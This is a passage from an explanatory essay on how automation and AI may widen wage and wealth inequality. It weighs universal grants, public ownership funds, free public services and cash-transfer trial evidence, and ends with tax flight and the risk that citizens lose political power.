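That test would miss so-so automation, which displaces workers while barely raising productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) estimated its effects in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. For each group, they measured how much of its 1980 pay came from routine jobs in industries that later automated. They inferred automation mainly from the fall in each industry's labour share. Wages in groups that had relied on these jobs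 then did much worse. This accounts for 50 to 70% of the change in wage differences between the groups from 1980 to 2016.

Weaker unions could also reduce an industry's labour share, so the measure might include their effect along with automation's. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this and for rising market power, and found that neither explained much. Their estimate does not cover the growing inequality within each group, such as between graduates of the same age.

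Automation can also make wealth more unequal. In *Uneven Growth*, Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo (2022) dropped the assumption that the return on capital eventually goes back to its old level. Automation increases the demand for capital, and in their model savers provide the extra capital only if it earns more. When the return rises from 5% to 6%, a household with $1 million in shares gains $10,000 a year, while a household with no savings gains nothing. If the first household reinvests everything for thirty years, it ends up a third richer than at 5%. The higher return also absorbs income that would otherwise go to wages, so pay at the bottom can stagnate.

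These findings rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots reduced jobs and pay in exposed American areas | Small nationally, large in places that made cars | Causal estimate from comparing areas; the national figures also need a model |
| Faster productivity growth goes with faster pay growth | 0.7 to 1 point for the median worker per point of productivity | Correlation over time in one country |
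| Automation widened wage gaps between groups | 50 to 70% of the change since 1980 | Statistical comparison of groups; the effect on the level of pay comes from a model |
| Automation raised the return on wealth | Part of the rise in inequality | Model fitted to American data |

Nobody has yet produced a causal estimate of AI's effect on the labour share.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter warning that AI could cause large-scale job displacement but also bring major gains in living standards. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab organised it, and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence letter called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people.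 It recommended no particular policy, which helps explain how so many people who disagree about policy could sign it.

### Lower prices

If firms compete, some of the gain reaches people without any policy. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

If a household spends 40% of its budget on goods and their prices halve, its purchasing power rises by a quarter, because what used to cost 100 now costs 80. A household with no income gains nothing, because it still can't buy the goods. Cheaper goods also do little for people who spend mostly on rent and care, because the supply of land is fixed and care still takes people's time. The 2.2% is an average over decades when rivals could usually copy an invention, so a few firms that controlled the best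 AI systems might keep a larger share.

### A grant for everyone

A government can instead tax part of the income and pay it out. Suppose a country's average income is $60,000 per person and everyone receives a quarter of that, or $15,000. The grants would cost a quarter of national income, so a flat tax of 25% on all income would pay for them. Someone with no other income would end up with $15,000, someone on $30,000 with $37,500, and someone on $200,000 with $165,000. At $60,000, the tax and the grant would cancel out.

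Most people therefore get back much of what they pay, and far less than a quarter of national income moves from richer to poorer people. But the tax rate still has to be 25 points higher, and the rate is what affects decisions to work.

Cancelling existing benefits would reduce the cost of a universal grant, though by less than it seems. The average retired American receives about $24,000 a year in Social Security, so replacing that pension with a $15,000 grant would leave the pensioner about $9,000 a year worse off. A 2017 OECD study of four European countries found that the money spent on working-age benefits would pay for a universal grant well below the poverty line.

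A falling labour share makes such grants harder to fund from present taxes. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. In the table below, the government takes 30% of pay and 15% of capital income, which is higher than their estimated rate for equipment and software.

| Labour share | Tax revenue, as a share of national income | Tax on capital income that would pay for the whole grant |
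|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 62.5% |
| 45% | 21.75% | 45% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 28% |

The 45% is roughly the share economists forecast for 2030 in the most extreme scenario published by Anthropic. The economy is also a third larger in that scenario, so the government would collect more money than before despite the smaller percentage.

The last column shows the opposite trend. When workers receive most of the income, no plausible tax on capital could fund a grant this large. If they received only a tenth, a rate that many countries already charge on profits would be enough. A government could therefore promise a fixed share of capital income instead of a fixed sum. A 20% levy would give everyone 8% of average income at today's labour share and 18% at a labour share of 10%, so the grant would grow only as people came to need it more.

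### Owning the machines

In August 1964, five months after the Triple Revolution memorandum, a Life (1964) editorial rejected the committee's guaranteed income as "instant socialism" and proposed letting workers own the machines. It compared shares in industry with the free farmland that the Homestead Acts had given to settlers a century earlier. Its main example came from *The New Capitalists* (1961), in which the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler proposed that banks lend ordinary people the money to buy newly issued shares. A public Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation would insure the loans, much as the government already insured mortgages.

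The dividends would repay the loan. If a household borrows $100,000 at 5% and the shares pay 8%, it repays the debt in about twenty years and then receives $8,000 a year in dividends. If the shares pay only 4%, the dividends do not cover the interest, and the loss falls on the insurer and therefore on taxpayers. Kelso also wanted firms to pay out nearly all their profits, which few do. Congress adopted a narrower version in the 1970s, the employee stock ownership plan, which now covers about 14 million Americans. Workers in these plans can lose both their jobs and their savings if their firm fails, and the plans offer nothing to people without jobs.

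Alaska shares ownership of part of its mineral wealth with every resident. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, which has paid an annual dividend since 1982. The fund holds more than $80 billion, or over $110,000 for each Alaskan, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000 because the state now spends most of what it draws from the fund on public services.

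Norway's oil fund is the largest of its kind, at about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend 3% of it a year, which is over $10,000 per person and covers about a quarter of the state budget. The fund pays no dividends to individuals, and even a fund this large could not finance a grant of a quarter of average income. To finance such a grant from returns alone, a public fund would need to own a share of the nation's capital equal to the tax rate in the table, which is well over half at today's labour share.

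A country without oil has to acquire the shares some other way. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. He estimated that this could pay every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade if companies and land doubled in value in that time. The public would acquire more of each taxed company every year.

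### Public services

Governments can also provide for people directly, as they already do with schools and, in many countries, hospitals. Gerlinde Verbist, Michael Förster and Maria Vaalavuo (2012) estimated that across the OECD these services were worth 76% of disposable income to the poorest fifth of households and 14% to the richest fifth. Health care, education and administration also account for much of the work required to meet the fuller list of needs for Britain, so a grant would need to be much larger if people had to buy these services at market prices.

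Free services could go further than cash. In 2017 researchers at University College London costed free housing, food, local transport and internet access for Britain at £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of national output. The total is low because the food and housing would go only to people in need, but filling particular gaps is still much cheaper than sending money to everyone. The disadvantage is that people have to take what the government provides, and a family that needs a car gets little from a free bus pass.

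Because services also need staff, their cost rises with wages, as Baumol predicted, but they could employ people whom offices and factories no longer need.

### What people do with the money

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income began in 2020. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped fund, chose 1,000 people at random in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000.

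Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 how cash payments affected recipients' work. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients were also 2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce. Their income apart from the payments fell by about $1,500 a year, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

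Recipients spent about $310 more a month, mainly on food, rent and transport. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these differences had disappeared by the second, and their physical health did not measurably improve. A follow-up found that parents who received the money spent more on their children, with little sign of better results at school. Another American trial, Baby's First Years, gave low-income mothers $333 a month and found no clear gains in their children's development at age four.

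Trials elsewhere found smaller effects on work or none. In Germany, 122 people living alone received €1,200 a month for three years, and they went on working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group. They also reported greater satisfaction and better mental health. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and in the main follow-up year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people. They could keep the money if they found a job, whereas ordinary benefits discourage finding one. In Alaska, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall but did increase part-time work.

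So grants of this size neither make people stop working nor transform their lives. The evidence has a large gap, however, because outsiders paid for the trials and nobody in them faced the higher taxes that a national scheme would need. All the payments except Alaska's were also temporary, and people who know the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs.

### Incentives, flight and political power

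Critics of grants worry most about this missing tax. A worker who already pays 30% on an extra dollar would pay 55% under the flat 25% levy, and would probably cut back on work more than people in the trials did. Defenders reply that people on means-tested benefits already lose much of each extra dollar as their benefits shrink, and that a grant would remove this penalty if it didn't shrink as they earned more. The objection also weakens as machines do more of the work. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, once machines do nearly all the work, output hardly falls if half of all workers stop. The difficult period comes before that, when most people's work is still needed but many have already lost their jobs.

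Owners of capital can also move it. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational firms shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main provisions. Governments can instead tax land, which cannot leave the country, or sales to people there, wherever the firm is based. Sales taxes take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, though a grant can more than make up the difference.

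National taxes also redistribute income mainly within a country. If robots in the United States replaced garment workers in Bangladesh, American taxpayers would have no legal duty to compensate those workers, and Bangladesh could not tax the robots. Norway's fund receives income from abroad by owning shares in thousands of foreign companies, but a country has to be rich to buy so many shares.

The most serious objection is that citizens could lose political power. Workers have won higher pay and public services partly because they could strike and because governments have needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If a state could raise its money from a few data centres, it would depend much less on its citizens' consent. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that rely on oil exports tend to be less democratic, which suggests that a state funded by data centres could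 become less democratic too.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they protect their benefits effectively because they vote. But most pensioners can claim to have earned their pensions through decades of contributions, and everyone else expects to grow old. People who had never worked would have neither advantage.

This is an argument for setting up a fund or a grant while workers still have bargaining power, but a later government can still reduce the payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and the state's supreme court ruled against them the following year. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee a dividend.
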